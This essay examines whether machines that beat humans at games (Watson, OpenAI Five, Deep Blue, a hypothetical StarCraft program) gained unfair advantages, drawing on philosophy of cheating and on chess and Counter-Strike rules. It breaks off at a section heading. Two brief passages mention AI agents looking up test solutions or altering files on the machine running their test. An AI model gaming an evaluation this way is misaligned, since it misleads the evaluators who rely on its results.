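Markoff (2011) reports in *Computer Wins on ‘Jeopardy!’* that Watson could press the button in as little as 10 milliseconds when it was highly confident, and more slowly when it wasn't. A hand surgeon quoted by The New Yorker (2011) said a person takes about 300 milliseconds to recognise a signal and another 100 to press the button.

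Before the match, IBM's Gondek answered this objection by pointing out that the best contestants don't wait for the light. They listen to the host and time their press for the end of the last word. This can be faster than any reaction to the light, and Watson could only react. He added that Watson sometimes didn't work out its answer in time to buzz.

To beat a confident Watson at its fastest, Jennings and Rutter had to press the buzzer within about 10 milliseconds after the light came on, so they had to guess when it would. If they pressed too early, they locked themselves out. They were good enough to time it right sometimes, but in one round on the second day Watson was first to the buzzer on 24 of 30 clues.

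Some viewers were indignant. In the letters that make up Machine Design's *Unfair advantage*, one reader wanted Watson to have "a delay in his wiring" and another wanted a computer that would fit inside a human skull. A third complained that Watson could predict when the question would end, when in fact the humans predicted and Watson reacted. The blog Messy Matters was more even-handed, arguing that Watson had an unfair advantage in reaction time and the humans had one in timing.

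After the match, IBM's researchers acknowledged that Watson had benefited from the "buzzer factor", and their own figures suggest that the benefit was large. Tesauro and colleagues estimated that when both opponents were also trying to buzz in, Watson would win the buzz about 80% of the time against average contestants, 73% against champions and 70% against the very best. Three equally quick players would each win a third of the time. From the records of the ten best human players, the team also estimated that someone at that level tries to buzz in on about 86% of clues and is right on about 92% of those. Such a player could correctly answer nearly four in five clues if given the chance, so Jennings and Rutter probably knew many of the answers that Watson gave.

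Besides buzzing quickly, Watson had to know the answers, which earlier question-answering systems were very bad at, and it chose its clues and bets well. In the team's simulations, its advanced strategies raised its rate of winning from 50% to 70%. The team would have answered the complaints much better by running the same simulator with Watson winning only a third of the contested buzzes than by making the argument about anticipation.

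Watson broke no rule, and both of its opponents said that its skill with the button was not necessarily an unfair advantage. Jennings wrote in Slate that even between humans, speed on the button wins more games than speed of thought. If so, a machine that wins by buzzing faster has still won at *Jeopardy!*. But people also took the match as evidence of how well a computer could understand English, and the score overstated that.

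### OpenAI Five's list of numbers

OpenAI Five got its information from an interface that Valve, Dota's publisher, provides for programs. In June 2018, OpenAI described this input as 20,000 numbers representing all the information a human is allowed to access. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019), the team's full account of the project, later reported an input of about 16,000 numbers.

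OpenAI Five did not receive information that Dota's rules hide from players. When an enemy hero disappeared into the fog of war, the program had only its last observation of that hero. Its input even left out a few things that humans can see. For a while, it didn't include the areas where one hero's shrapnel rains down. OpenAI Five learned to walk out of these areas, because its input showed its health falling, but it didn't learn to avoid walking in.

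The program had an advantage because it received everything on the list at once. The game runs at 30 frames a second and the program received a new list every fourth frame, so it took in about 120,000 values a second while its opponents clicked from unit to unit. Giving the human team the same list wouldn't have made the match fairer, because nobody could read it. The advantage depended on both the form of the information and the program's ability to process it.

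Canaan and colleagues report that the Motherboard article that called this "basically cheating" also compared OpenAI Five to a team with "telepathy". The comparison is wrong if it means that the five programs sent each other messages. OpenAI said the programs had no communication channel, and Dota shares what each player can see with the whole team anyway. Irpan (2018) had expected that each program would at least need information about what the others were doing, but found that each chose only its own actions. Still, the five were copies of the same network and received nearly the same numbers as input, which may be a good substitute for communication.

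OpenAI Five also reacted quickly, in about 80 milliseconds on average in June 2018, which OpenAI acknowledged was faster than a human. Greg Brockman of OpenAI explained the figure in The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2* (2018). The program looked only at every fourth frame, so an event could wait zero to three frames before the program saw it, or 1.5 on average, and the program could respond one frame later. At 33 milliseconds per frame, those 2.5 frames take 82.5 milliseconds. The original delay was therefore a by-product of how often the program looked.

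In July, before a public match against much stronger players, OpenAI raised the delay to 200 milliseconds. It said it had seen no evidence that this changed the program's play, because OpenAI Five's strength came more from teamwork and coordination than from reflexes. On 5 August the program won a best-of-three against a team in the 99.95th percentile of players (OpenAI, 2018). The humans won only the third game, for which the audience had deliberately picked bad heroes for the machine. The result fits OpenAI's explanation, but it isn't a clean test of the delay, because OpenAI had also changed which parts of the game the program had to handle. The version that Berner and colleagues describe beat the world champions 2–0 in April 2019 with a reaction time of between 167 and 267 milliseconds.

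Delaying a machine's reactions doesn't make them less reliable. A human who can react in 200 milliseconds will still miss a spell on the other side of the screen while checking someone's health. OpenAI Five never missed a spell because it was looking elsewhere. That may be why Mike Cook thought some of its interruptions were impossible for people even after OpenAI had slowed it down. If so, its apparent advantage in reflexes was partly an advantage in information, and a longer delay was the wrong way to correct it.

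Berner and colleagues concede that the program saw everything at once, but don't believe that this significantly biased comparisons with humans. They say they used the list because they wanted to study strategy and decision-making rather than vision, and because drawing every frame of every training game would have multiplied the computing power they needed. These are good reasons for using the list, but they aren't evidence that it made little difference to the results.

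### Opening books, endgame tables and Kasparov's suspicion

An opening book lists good moves for known positions near the start of a chess game, so that a program can play them without calculating. An endgame table gives the result of perfect play for positions with only a few pieces left. Programmers build it by working backwards from checkmate. Deep Blue used both in 1997, when it beat Kasparov by 3½ points to 2½.

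Most competitions between humans ban players from consulting opening books or endgame tables. But grandmasters memorise many openings, so a program with an opening book resembles a very well-prepared human. The comparison is a weaker defence of endgame tables, because nobody could memorise one, and a program that reaches a position in the table only has to look up its move.

Canaan and colleagues consider giving the human the tables as well, and follow the idea to an absurd conclusion. Some philosophers hold that whether a resource is inside or outside the head makes little difference to a thinker's abilities. On that view, the human could also borrow the entire chess program, and the match would be the program against itself. Banning the machine's unfair techniques is also a problem, because everything a program does is calculation or following instructions, and a strict enough critic could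 ban all of it.

*Jeopardy!* found a workable line between these extremes by banning research during a game. IBM therefore cut Watson's internet connection before each game began, as Nedeff of the National Archives of Game Show History recounts. Watson could still use anything it had already stored, the equivalent of 200 million pages, because that counted as memory rather than research.

The same line would allow Deep Blue's tables. It formally treats humans and machines alike, but favours the side with the larger memory. It also needs a safeguard against stored answers, as opposed to stored knowledge. This problem has returned with agents that look up the solutions to tests. For Watson's practice games, the show supplied episodes it had recorded but not yet broadcast, so no contestant could have seen the clues.

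Kasparov had a stronger complaint than the one about the tables. He argued that IBM should have shown him Deep Blue's previous games before the match. A human challenger for the world title would have had a long public record, and IBM's team could study Kasparov's. Withholding the games broke no rule, but it is hard to see why chess should reward a player for being unknown. A rule requiring both sides to share their recent games would have solved the problem with little burden on either side.

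Kasparov's best-known accusation was more serious. He suspected that a person had intervened in the second game, because Deep Blue played parts of it in a style that struck him as human. An article in the Weekly Standard, which Canaan and colleagues cite, also credited the win with creativity and humanity. IBM denied the accusation and said its people had intervened only between games, when the rules allowed them to modify the program. Kasparov asked for the machine's logs, which IBM at first refused to release but later published.

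Secret help from a grandmaster during play would have broken the rules and been a deception, and the result would have meant nothing as a win for a machine. No evidence has emerged that it happened. But IBM had built the machine, sponsored the match and kept the records, so its word alone was unlikely to reassure a suspicious opponent. A neutral referee with access to the logs could have dealt with the accusation on the day.

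### Does it matter if reading the screen is easy?

A defender of OpenAI Five could say that turning a picture into a list of facts is a solved problem, so making the program do it would add nothing to the contest.

In 2019, Canaan and colleagues pointed out that a human who sees a coin, a spider and a fire in an unfamiliar game will guess which to collect, which to attack and which to avoid. They described building such knowledge into a visual system as an unsolved problem. Programs have since become far better at interpreting pictures, so suppose that one can now read any screen perfectly.

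A program that played from the picture would know only what was on the screen, however well it recognised things. In Dota much of the map is off the screen at any moment, and some facts appear only after a click. The program would have to decide where to look, use actions to look there, and accept that it might miss something elsewhere. OpenAI Five skipped the work of finding things as well as the work of recognising them, and the defence covers only the recognising.

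A machine that played from the screen would still have some advantages. Canaan and colleagues note that a program reading pixels can judge whether a target is within range of a spell much more accurately than a person can. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018) reports that DeepMind's agents for the shooting game Quake III, which played from pixels, were faster than humans at tagging an opponent who came into view.

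How much the form of the input matters depends on why someone built the program. Irpan (2017), in *Emergency Post Because OpenAI Just Revealed Their Dota 2 1v1 Bot*, says researchers write game-playing programs to prove that a computer can beat humans or to develop new machine learning techniques. A list of facts is fine for developing techniques. Irpan had no objection to OpenAI Five's input, though he thought it went well beyond what any human can observe. Canaan and colleagues add that requiring researchers to solve computer vision first would delay a lot of interesting work on strategy.

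Whether a program has beaten humans at their own game depends partly on whether the work it skipped is part of the game. In chess and Go it isn't. In *Jeopardy!*, reading the clue hardly counts as part of the game, but reacting to the buzzer light does. Dota and StarCraft players spend years learning to keep track of a battle they can see only a piece at a time, and they consider this part of what makes a player good. A program that receives the whole battle as a list has skipped that part of the game, even though no rule required it to use a screen.

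## Can a player who breaks no rule still be cheating?

In ordinary speech, a player who breaks no rule can still be cheating. In a tennis match without an umpire, each player decides whether the balls on their own side were in or out. Philosophy Now's *Galahad vs Odysseus* points out that players who call a ball out when they suspect it was good break no rule. They violate only what tennis players know as "the code", but everyone regards them as cheats.

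It is harder to say whether a machine can cheat by being too fast, because there may be no rule against that either. Philosophers of sport have argued for decades about what cheating is and whether a cheat can win. They had human players in mind, and their theories lead to different answers when one of the players is a program.

Suppose a program plays a professional at a strategy game like StarCraft II. It sees only what the rules allow, and its decisions are about as good as the professional's. In the decisive battle, it controls forty units individually, pulling each one back just before it would die, and wins with an army that would lose under human control. The published rules set no limit on speed. The professional knows that the opponent is a program, but nobody has discussed how fast it would be. This case is simpler than AlphaStar's games against MaNa, because DeepMind had capped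 AlphaStar's actions and made public claims about its speed.

### What it takes to play a game

Much of the debate starts from the work of Bernard Suits, a philosopher at the University of Waterloo. *What Is a Game?* (Suits, 1967) begins by comparing games with work, where people look for the most efficient way to reach a goal. Someone who only wanted a ball in a hole would drop it in by hand rather than hit it with a stick from several hundred yards away. *The Elements of Sport* (Suits, 1973) divides the playing of a game into four elements.

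Every game has a goal that one can describe without mentioning the game, such as a ball in a hole or a boxer on the floor for a count of ten. Suits calls this the pre-lusory goal, from *ludus*, the Latin for game. Reaching this goal is different from winning, since a runner who cuts across the infield may cross the finish line first without winning the race.

A game also permits only some means of reaching the goal. Shooting a boxer in the head would keep him down for ten seconds, but it isn't a way to win a boxing match.

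The constitutive rules put obstacles in the player's path by forbidding the most efficient ways to reach the goal. Suits distinguishes them from rules of skill, such as "keep your eye on the ball." Breaking a rule of skill means playing badly, but Suits says that a player who breaks a constitutive rule isn't playing the game at all.

Finally, players must accept the constitutive rules just because doing so makes the game possible. Suits calls this the lusory attitude and illustrates it with two travellers. Smith wants to get from A to C, but a rule forbids him to take the quickest route, through B. He asks Jones, who is making the same trip, to sign a petition against the rule. Jones refuses. He has no particular interest in being at C, but he is racing Robinson to get there without going through B, and that race would not exist without the rule.

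Suits also gives a short version, which he admits is only roughly accurate: a game is "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles".

In StarCraft II, the pre-lusory goal is a map with none of the opponent's buildings left. A player could reach it more efficiently by getting free soldiers or unplugging the opponent's keyboard. The rules forbid both, but they don't forbid controlling forty units at once.

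Suits's *The Grasshopper* (1978) classifies people by whether they recognise a game's rules and its goal (The Marginalian, 2026). Players recognise both. Triflers recognise the rules but not the goal, like someone who makes legal chess moves only to form a pretty pattern with the pieces. Cheats recognise the goal but not the rules, and spoilsports recognise neither. The program in the test case pursues the goal and stays within the rules, so it looks like a player, though its classification may also depend on its attitude.

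### Can a cheat win?

Suits thought that a cheat can't win, because you can't really win a game unless you play it, and you can't really play it unless you obey its rules. A golfer who gets a trophy by lying about the score hasn't won the tournament. Philosophers call Suits's conclusion the logical incompatibility thesis.

Many people find the thesis that a cheater can't win absurd. After Thierry Henry's handball helped France beat Ireland in a World Cup play-off in 2009, an Irish fan who accepted the thesis could have said that France hadn't won. The Philosophers' Magazine says that of course France won, and did so as a direct result of the cheating. The philosopher David Papineau wrote that the thesis is "the kind of thing that gives philosophy a bad name".

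Craig Lehman raised a similar objection in 1981. Many baseball fans believed that the pitcher Gaylord Perry threw illegal spitballs, but nobody concluded that the games he pitched weren't baseball games. Lehman and another critic, Oliver Leaman, thought that cheats can still be playing because they break only a few rules. MacRae (2023), in *Why the rules do not prohibit cheating in sports*, agrees that cheats sometimes win but rejects this explanation, comparing cheats to bank robbers, who also obey most laws while they are in the bank.

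MacRae's own explanation is that there are two ways to forbid something. One is to treat it as void, as the law treats an invalid will, which has no effect. Likewise, the rules of chess specify every permitted move, so an illegal move isn't a move. The other is to punish an act without treating it as void, as the law also does. A hockey foul is illegitimate but still part of the match, and the officials are there to penalise it. Since officials can't see everything, some cheats go undetected and win. MacRae thinks the saying "cheaters never win" uses "win" as a term of honour, much as someone may say that a coward is not a man.

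Wolf-Root (2018), in *Pre-Game Cheating and Playing the Game*, defends Suits's thesis by making it more modest. A golfer who nudges her ball a millimetre towards the hole with her foot is not playing golf at that moment, but she may be playing it just before and just after. Wolf-Root argues that Suits defined playing a game, so one broken rule doesn't mean the whole game never happened.

Even the modest thesis runs into what Wolf-Root, following Michael Ridge, calls the paradox of cheating. These four claims can't all be true:

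1. Someone who is playing a game at a given moment is following its rules at that moment.
2. Someone who is cheating at a game at a given moment is breaking its rules at that moment.
3. Someone who is cheating at a game at a given moment is playing it at that moment.
4. Cheating is possible.

Wolf-Root gives up the third claim. Ridge defends it with a case from tournament chess, where a player whose first two moves are both illegal loses the game and rating points. Ridge thinks it odd to say that someone lost a game they never played. Wolf-Root answers that the loss is only a matter of how the chess federation keeps its records. A sprinter who doesn't turn up for a heat also "loses" it, in the sense of not qualifying.

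Wolf-Root's version is easier to believe than the original, but less useful to a losing player who disputes the result, because it no longer settles whether a golfer who nudged the ball once won the tournament.

In a computer game, the software automatically rejects many illegal moves. If a StarCraft player orders a unit they can't afford, the unit doesn't appear. A player who wants to cheat usually has to go outside the game, by altering the software or getting forbidden help. The program in the test case did neither, so the incompatibility thesis gives no reason to doubt its win. To call the program a cheat, one needs a theory on which a player can cheat without breaking a written rule.

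### Formalism and the rulebook

Formalists define playing, winning and cheating entirely by a game's formal rules. In the test case, no rule forbids fast unit control, and the program used no other forbidden means. Formalists would therefore conclude that it won without cheating.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Sport* (2020), critics usually object that formalism provides no way to judge whether a rule is good, or to judge conduct that the rulebook doesn't mention. Superhuman unit control is conduct of this kind, so a critic could say that formalists clear the program of cheating only because they have no rule to judge it by.

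But a formalist can still object to the match by faulting its rules. Suits says the inventor of a game draws lines between permitted and forbidden means, and can draw them too tightly or too loosely. If the rules of a race keep runners on the track but put the finish line off it, nobody can win. If the rules of golf allowed a ball with a homing device that guaranteed a hole in one, anybody could win, and the game would be dull. Suits blames the rules for this and doesn't call the golfer who uses the ball a cheat.

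The philosopher R. Scott Kretchmar argues that people design games to give humans a challenge that is neither too hard nor too easy, and that a game that doesn't do this fails in its purpose. On this view, the rules of StarCraft are good for humans but too loose for the program. One of Korzekwa's readers made much the same point about superhuman micro. The remedy is to write a better rule for the next match, which doesn't change the result of the last one.

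Formalists have more trouble with rules that players break all the time. They usually distinguish these regulative rules, which carry a penalty but don't stop the game when broken, from constitutive rules. Graham McFee objects that the line between the two is unclear. A footballer who handles the ball to stop an attack commits a foul, but if all the players did it constantly, they would no longer be playing football. An opponent of the program might argue similarly that pulling back one damaged unit is ordinary play, but pulling back forty at once feels like another game. A formalist needn't accept this, because pulling back units in StarCraft, unlike handling the ball in football, breaks no rule.

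### Conventionalism and the ethos of a game

In 1981 Fred D'Agostino argued that a game has both written rules and an ethos, a set of unofficial conventions that determine how players and officials apply those rules. Footballers in a park often ignore the offside rule, while professionals can't. Basketball is officially a non-contact sport, but how much contact counts as a foul depends on who is playing.

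*Cheaters Never Prosper?* (Hemmingsen, 2020) describes how D'Agostino's theory distinguishes three kinds of conduct. Some acts are permissible because they follow the rules. Others break the rules but are acceptable, so they still belong to the game. The rest are unacceptable and fall outside the game.

These categories are mainly useful for excusing people who break rules. To show that the program is cheating, a conventionalist needs a convention against something the rules allow. Football has one: players kick the ball out of play when someone is injured. No written rule requires this, but other players will blame anyone who doesn't do it. The tennis code works the same way.

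Such a convention is hard to find in StarCraft. Players admire precise unit control and have no custom of holding back. They all play at human speed, but only because they have no choice. Moore (2019), in *Formalism Conventionalized*, uses the philosopher David Lewis's account of conventions to explain how groups settle which rules they are playing by. In Lewis's account, people follow a convention because others do, and could have followed a different one, as with driving on the left or the right. Human players never chose human speed over an alternative, so a program that exceeds it doesn't break a convention between them.

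Players may expect other things of machines, such as keeping to the typical mechanical limits in Chua and colleagues' definition of a fair AI opponent. If enough players share those expectations, they form a convention, which the program in the test case broke.

Stephen Sniderman, as summarised in course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, holds that people can play together without anarchy because they share conventions, experience and human nature, and that this excludes machines and animals from our games. If he is right, a program can neither keep nor break a convention.

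But the people who built the program chose to enter it in a human game, and they can learn the game's conventions or ask about them. A footballer who knew only the rulebook might be forgiven the first time he played on while an opponent lay injured, but not the fifth. Likewise, the team behind the first program to play a professional could say that nobody had told them what players expected, but a team that did the same thing after the public argument over AlphaStar could hardly say so.

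A conventionalist's answer therefore depends on what players expected of machines at the time of the match. A well-known objection to conventionalism is that a community's conventions can be bad. The encyclopedia's examples are a custom of never passing the ball to a black player and one of spitting at opponents. StarCraft players could in principle adopt a convention that any win by a machine is cheating, and a theory that bases cheating only on convention could not explain what was wrong with it.

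William J. Morgan tries to answer the objection with "deep" conventions, which express why people play a sport. Amateurs who play for love of the game and professionals who play for a living have different deep conventions, so they judge training and tactical fouls differently. People who play StarCraft to find out how good a person can become may likewise judge the program more harshly than people who want to know which strategies are best. Critics reply that deep conventions need judging too.

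### Interpretivism and the skills a game tests

Interpretivists think that a sport's rules and conventions both depend on principles that give the sport its point. Robert L. Simon, one of the first to defend this view, called it broad internalism. He drew on Ronald Dworkin's theory that judges should interpret law in light of principles such as justice. J. S. Russell applied the idea to referees, arguing that they should interpret the rules to maintain and foster the excellences that players show in pursuing the game's goal.

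Russell's main example is an 1887 baseball game between Louisville and Brooklyn. Reddy Mack of Louisville had just scored when he got in the way of Brooklyn's catcher, who was trying to tag the next Louisville runner, and that runner scored too. The rules barred only base runners from interfering with fielders, and Mack was no longer a base runner. The umpire called the second runner out anyway. Russell argues that if the umpire had applied the rules as written, players who had already scored could have fought with fielders, and the game might have become a "nine-inning-long wrestling match". The umpire ruled to keep baseball a test of running, batting, throwing and catching. The league later changed the rule.

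An interpretivist judging the program has to ask what StarCraft tests. If it tests strategy, and quick hands are only a way to carry it out, then a program that wins by speed has spoiled the test, as wrestling would have spoiled baseball, and a referee would have good reason not to count the win.

If execution is one of the skills that StarCraft tests, the program showed more of that skill than any human ever has, and Russell's principle seems to count in its favour. There is a good case that execution is one of those skills. Suits observes that how a player moves the pieces has nothing to do with skill at chess, which people can play by mail. StarCraft happens in real time, so nobody could play it that way, and professionals spend years practising their control.

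But the kind of execution the game tests matters. A cyclist can cover a marathon's 42 kilometres faster than any runner, but nobody would say the cyclist ran well. If players admire hand-eye coordination, a program that selects units from a list has not shown that skill, however good its results. Philosophers disagree about whether esports test physical skills, and the verdict on the test case depends partly on who is right.

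It seems most plausible that StarCraft tests strategy and execution together. A human can't control everything at once, so even the fastest professional has to decide which fight to neglect. Perfect execution can make many of those decisions unnecessary, as TLO's remarks about the early AlphaStar suggest. An interpretivist could say that this much skill at execution undermines the test of strategy, so a referee should limit it.

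Critics of interpretivism complain that its principles are too vague to guide anyone in practice, and the program's case supports their complaint. The umpire in 1887 could easily tell that baseball isn't a test of wrestling, but two reasonable StarCraft players could disagree about whether their game is a test of hand speed. They might both be right, because people can value the same game for different reasons.

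### What the cheat has to intend

The theories so far are about games. Stuart Green and Bernard Gert considered cheating more generally, and Green included cheating on taxes and in marriage. Both made the cheat's purpose part of their definitions.

In *Cheating*, Green (2004) counts breaking a rule as cheating only if the rule meets several conditions. It must be mandatory and prescriptive, telling people what to do and not just describing what they do. It must govern conduct, not the decisions of officials. It must also regulate a practice that exists without it. Here Green differs from Suits, whose cheats break the rules that define the game. The rule must be fair, and officials must enforce it evenly. The cheat must also intend to gain an advantage over someone with whom they have a cooperative, rule-governed relationship.

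The list does not include deception. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Lying, Cheating, and Stealing*, a review of Green's later book, finds plausible his claim that cheating only sometimes involves deception. Gert gives the example of a chief executive who cheats openly at the company golf tournament.

The program in the test case does not meet Green's first condition. "Nobody can control forty units at once" describes a limit of human players but doesn't tell them to do anything. A sport can turn such a description into a rule. MacRae mentions the hurdler Devon Allen, whom officials disqualified at the 2022 world championships because he left his blocks a thousandth of a second too soon after the gun. The sport sets a minimum reaction time and treats anyone who reacts faster as having guessed when the gun would fire. Without that rule, Allen's start would have been legal.

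Suppose the two sides had agreed to cap the program's actions, and the program exceeded the cap. That would meet the prescriptive condition and most of the others.

| Green's other conditions | A program that exceeds an agreed cap |
| --- | --- |
| The rule is mandatory. | Yes, because the cap is a condition of the match. |
| It regulates the practice and doesn't define it. | Yes, because people play StarCraft without a cap. |
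| It governs conduct. | Yes, because it limits what the program may do. |
| It is fair, and officials enforce it evenly. | Arguable. The cap applies to one side only, but no human could exceed it in a fight. |
| The cheat intends to gain an advantage. | Yes, if the team set the program to exceed the cap. No, if a bug caused it. |
| The two sides have a cooperative relationship governed by rules. | Yes, between the professional and the team. Doubtful between the professional and the program. |

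Gert's definition is broader. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, a cheat attempts to gain an advantage that the players' agreement doesn't permit, or that violates the norms they are expected to follow. This covers the tennis player who breaks the code, and it might cover the program, but only if there was an agreement or a norm about speed. Nobody mentioned speed in the test case, so the answer depends on what the professional could reasonably assume and whether the team knew it. If the team trained the program to win, was somewhat surprised by how it fought, and never thought about what the professional expected, then the team didn't attempt to gain an improper advantage, even though it gained an advantage.

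### The best argument on each side

The best argument that the program cheated is that it avoided the game's main obstacle. StarCraft gives players more to do than anyone can manage, so a large part of playing well is deciding what to leave undone. The prices and strengths of the units make sense only for players with this problem. The program didn't have it, and won with an army that should have lost. No rule forbade this because no player had ever been able to do it, just as baseball's rule-makers hadn't thought of someone like Mack. A team that knows its program wins this way and enters it anyway is taking a victory it knows the game wasn't designed to allow.

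A defender can reply that Mack was wrestling in a game that doesn't test wrestling, while the program was controlling units in a game that is largely about that. Athletes also differ in how hard they find the same obstacle. People with Marfan syndrome tend to have long limbs and flexible joints, which help in swimming and basketball, and nobody excludes them. Also, the umpire in 1887 could disallow the run without calling Mack a cheat. So even if the argument is right about the purpose of StarCraft, it shows only that the program had an unfair advantage and perhaps that the win shouldn't count. To show that anybody cheated, it still needs the premise about what the team knew.

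The best argument that the program did not cheat is that the professional agreed to play it under published rules, and the match followed those rules. Professionals know that computers are fast, and this player could have asked for a limit on the program's speed. Losers often discover during a game that their opponent can do something they hadn't expected. Calling the win cheating afterwards would condemn the winner under a rule that nobody had made.

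An opponent of the program can answer that people never state everything they agree to. Two tennis players, for example, don't promise each other before a match to call the lines honestly. If the team knew that the professional expected a test of strategy at roughly human speed, and kept quiet in order to win, then the professional agreed to one contest and got another. This is a good answer, but it doesn't apply to a team that says beforehand how fast its program is.

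In the test case as described, the defence is stronger. Nobody misled the professional, and it isn't clear that anyone broke an understanding. The judgement would reverse if, for example, the team had promised human speed or ignored a request for a cap, even with every move of the game unchanged.

### Can a machine cheat if it never accepted the rules?

A simpler defence is that a machine can't cheat at all. Cheating means betraying an agreement, and a program has never agreed to anything. It doesn't know it is playing a professional, and it follows the rules only because the game blocks illegal commands.

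Suits's definition gives this defence some support. He requires players to accept the rules knowingly, for the sake of the game, and a program trained to win probably doesn't do that. Ridge assumes that one can cheat at a game only while playing it. If that is right and the program isn't playing, it can't cheat.

But Suits thought that only someone who is playing can win, so a team that uses his definition to clear its program of cheating must also accept that the program didn't win. Most people wouldn't go that far, and the encyclopedia assumes that computers can play games like chess. If a program can play a game without accepting the rules as a human does, it isn't obvious why it couldn't also cheat without breaking faith as a human does.

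A machine that breaks no rule could even be closer to Suits's cheat, who cares about the goal but not the rules, than to his player. On Suits's view, someone who would break the rules whenever they could do so undetected isn't really playing, even if the chance never comes. This hardly matters for a program that can give only legal orders. But an AI agent that can read a test's instructions and also change files on the computer running the test does get the chance, and evaluators can observe what it does. Some evaluators define cheating without regard to whether the agent meant to deceive anyone.

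The defence also leaves out the people behind the program. The team that entered it understood and accepted the rules, and Green's cooperative relationship is between that team and the professional. Similarly, a cyclist who hides a motor in the frame is cheating, even though a motor cannot agree to rules. If a team sets its program to exceed an agreed cap, the professional can accuse the team of cheating without first settling whether a program can accept rules.

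## Why is machine precision banned when a human player borrows it?

Organisers ban human players from using a machine's precision because a player who does so is no longer competing in the kind of contest he entered. When Deep Blue played Kasparov in 1997, nobody objected to a computer choosing the moves, because the computer was the announced player. If Kasparov had received the same moves through a hidden earpiece in a game against another grandmaster, he would have been cheating, even though the moves would have been just as good. He made the same kind of complaint when he suspected that Deep Blue had human help, since the announced player would then not have been choosing its moves alone.

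A chess program, or engine, helps a human player make better decisions. In video games, people more often use machines for perfect execution, such as pressing a key at exactly the right instant. Organisers have written rules about both kinds of help.

### What chess federations allow

The basic rule of FIDE, the international chess federation, is in *Article 11*, which forbids players to use "any notes, sources of information or advice" during play. This covers notebooks and a friend's whispered advice as well as engines.

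Players also lose the game if they evidently have an unapproved electronic device on them at the venue, unless the event's regulations set a milder penalty. The arbiter doesn't have to prove that anyone consulted the device, which makes the ban easier to enforce. But forgetting a phone in a pocket isn't cheating by FIDE's own definition. FIDE's *Anti-Cheating Regulations* (2018) define cheating during a game as deliberately using, or trying to use, devices or other sources of advice. FIDE (2024) kept that wording in its update.

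Correspondence players, who may take days over a move, have different rules. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) lets them consult any publicly available source, including engines, books and endgame tables. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* describes players who look through all of an opponent's past games, search for positions with similar pawn structures, and use the engines Leela and Stockfish. Since January 2026 the federation's rules have explicitly required every rated event to allow computers. Players must still decide their own moves and may not discuss a position from a current game with another person, except a teammate in a team event.

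The Correspondence Chess League of America's *rules of play* allow players to take suggestions from an engine in "Advanced" games but not in "Traditional" ones.

| Contest | Books and databases during play | Engines | Advice from other people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Over the board, FIDE rules | No | No | No |
| Correspondence, "Traditional" | Yes | No | No |
| Correspondence, "Advanced" | Yes | Yes | No |
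| Correspondence, international federation | Yes | Yes | Only from teammates in team events |

In international correspondence chess, a player may take a move from Stockfish but not from a grandmaster, whose advice would probably be worse. This rule makes sense if the contest is meant to rank how well one person can research a position with tools open to everyone, though it would be a strange way to keep out strong help.

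ICCF probably allows engines partly because it can't search players' homes, but that can't be the whole explanation. CCLA has the same problem and still runs games without engines. ICCF also forbids players from telephoning a friend for advice, even though it couldn't easily catch them.

### Scripts and aiming aids

Counter-Strike, a team shooting game from Dota's publisher, Valve, lets players write scripts that run a list of commands when they press a single key. The league rules in Vincenti's *European Counter Strike League* ban most scripts, including "no recoil" scripts. A gun in Counter-Strike climbs as it fires, and a no-recoil script automatically makes the mouse movements that players otherwise practise to keep it on target.

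The same league allows scripts for buying equipment, which also save time and prevent mistakes, so it doesn't treat all automation as cheating. Buying equipment isn't the skill that a shooting tournament is meant to test.

An aimbot goes further than a script, because it finds an opponent and moves the player's aim onto them. Its accuracy would be fine in a tournament for aimbots, but in a ranking of people by how well they shoot, it gives players credit for shots they didn't aim. Valve's anti-cheat system bans accounts that use such software. ESL (2026), which runs a major professional circuit, now honours those bans for five years after Valve issues them, up from two.

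### Valve's line between a key press and a script

A device that does only a small part of the player's work is harder to judge. In Counter-Strike, a moving player shoots inaccurately. To fire, a player running left has to let go of the left key and tap the right one, which stops the character almost at once. Players call this counter-strafing. If they let go too late, they briefly hold both keys, the two commands cancel out, and the character takes longer to stop. If they let go too early, they waste time before the tap.

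Some newer keyboards solve this timing problem. With a feature that the manufacturer Razer calls Snap Tap, the keyboard cancels the left key as soon as the player presses the right one, even if the player is still holding the left key. The player still has to decide when to stop and press a key, but no longer has to time the release.

Valve banned such features on 19 August 2024. It described coordination and reaction time as key to mastering the game, and objected to automation that bypasses these skills (announcement reposted in Valerie, 2024, *Valve is cracking down on Snap Tap keyboards and more binds*). It said it might remove players from matches on its official servers if it suspected them of "automating multiple player actions from a single game input". The game also began to ignore, by default, any key setting that combines several movement or attack commands.

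Valve did not object to reliable timing itself. Many players had used scripts to release a grenade at the same point in every jump so that it landed in the same place each time. Valve acknowledged that these scripts made new plays possible, and it changed the game so that everyone could make the throws reliably without a script. In effect, it decided that Counter-Strike should test how precisely players stop moving but not how precisely they time that throw, though another designer could reasonably have chosen the opposite.

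PC Gamer's *Valve says 'we've decided to draw a clear line'* calls the ban something of a reversal, because Valve had previously allowed such automated inputs, also called macros. Players who used Snap Tap before the ban were therefore not breaking Valve's rules. An analysis of match recordings, reported in esports.gg's *valve ban snap tap and other movement automations in cs2*, counted six professionals using it at IEM Dallas 2024, a major tournament.

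Tournament organisers had to decide whether to follow Valve. ESL (2024) banned the feature at its in-person events but postponed a decision about online ones until it could detect the feature and enforce a ban. ESL (2025) then wrote a general ban into its rulebook, with penalties ranging from losing a map to disqualification, and dropped its old exception for jump-throw scripts. devtrackers.gg's *Counter-Strike 2 Dev Tracker* records that in September Valve gave people who run their own servers optional tools to detect automated counter-strafing.

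That month the team HEROIC had to forfeit a map it had won in ESL's league because one of its players, René Madsen, was using a keyboard with Snap Tap switched on. Linea Laterale's *HEROIC Penalized in ESL Pro League for Using Banned SnapTap Feature* reports that Madsen said he had disabled the feature after Valve's ban and hadn't realised it was active. If so, he broke a rule without deceiving anyone, and it wouldn't have been cheating under a definition like FIDE's, which requires deliberate use. ESL still had good reason to overturn the result, because HEROIC's opponents had played against someone with a kind of help that the contest excluded, whether or not he knew it was on.

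### Speedruns made one frame at a time

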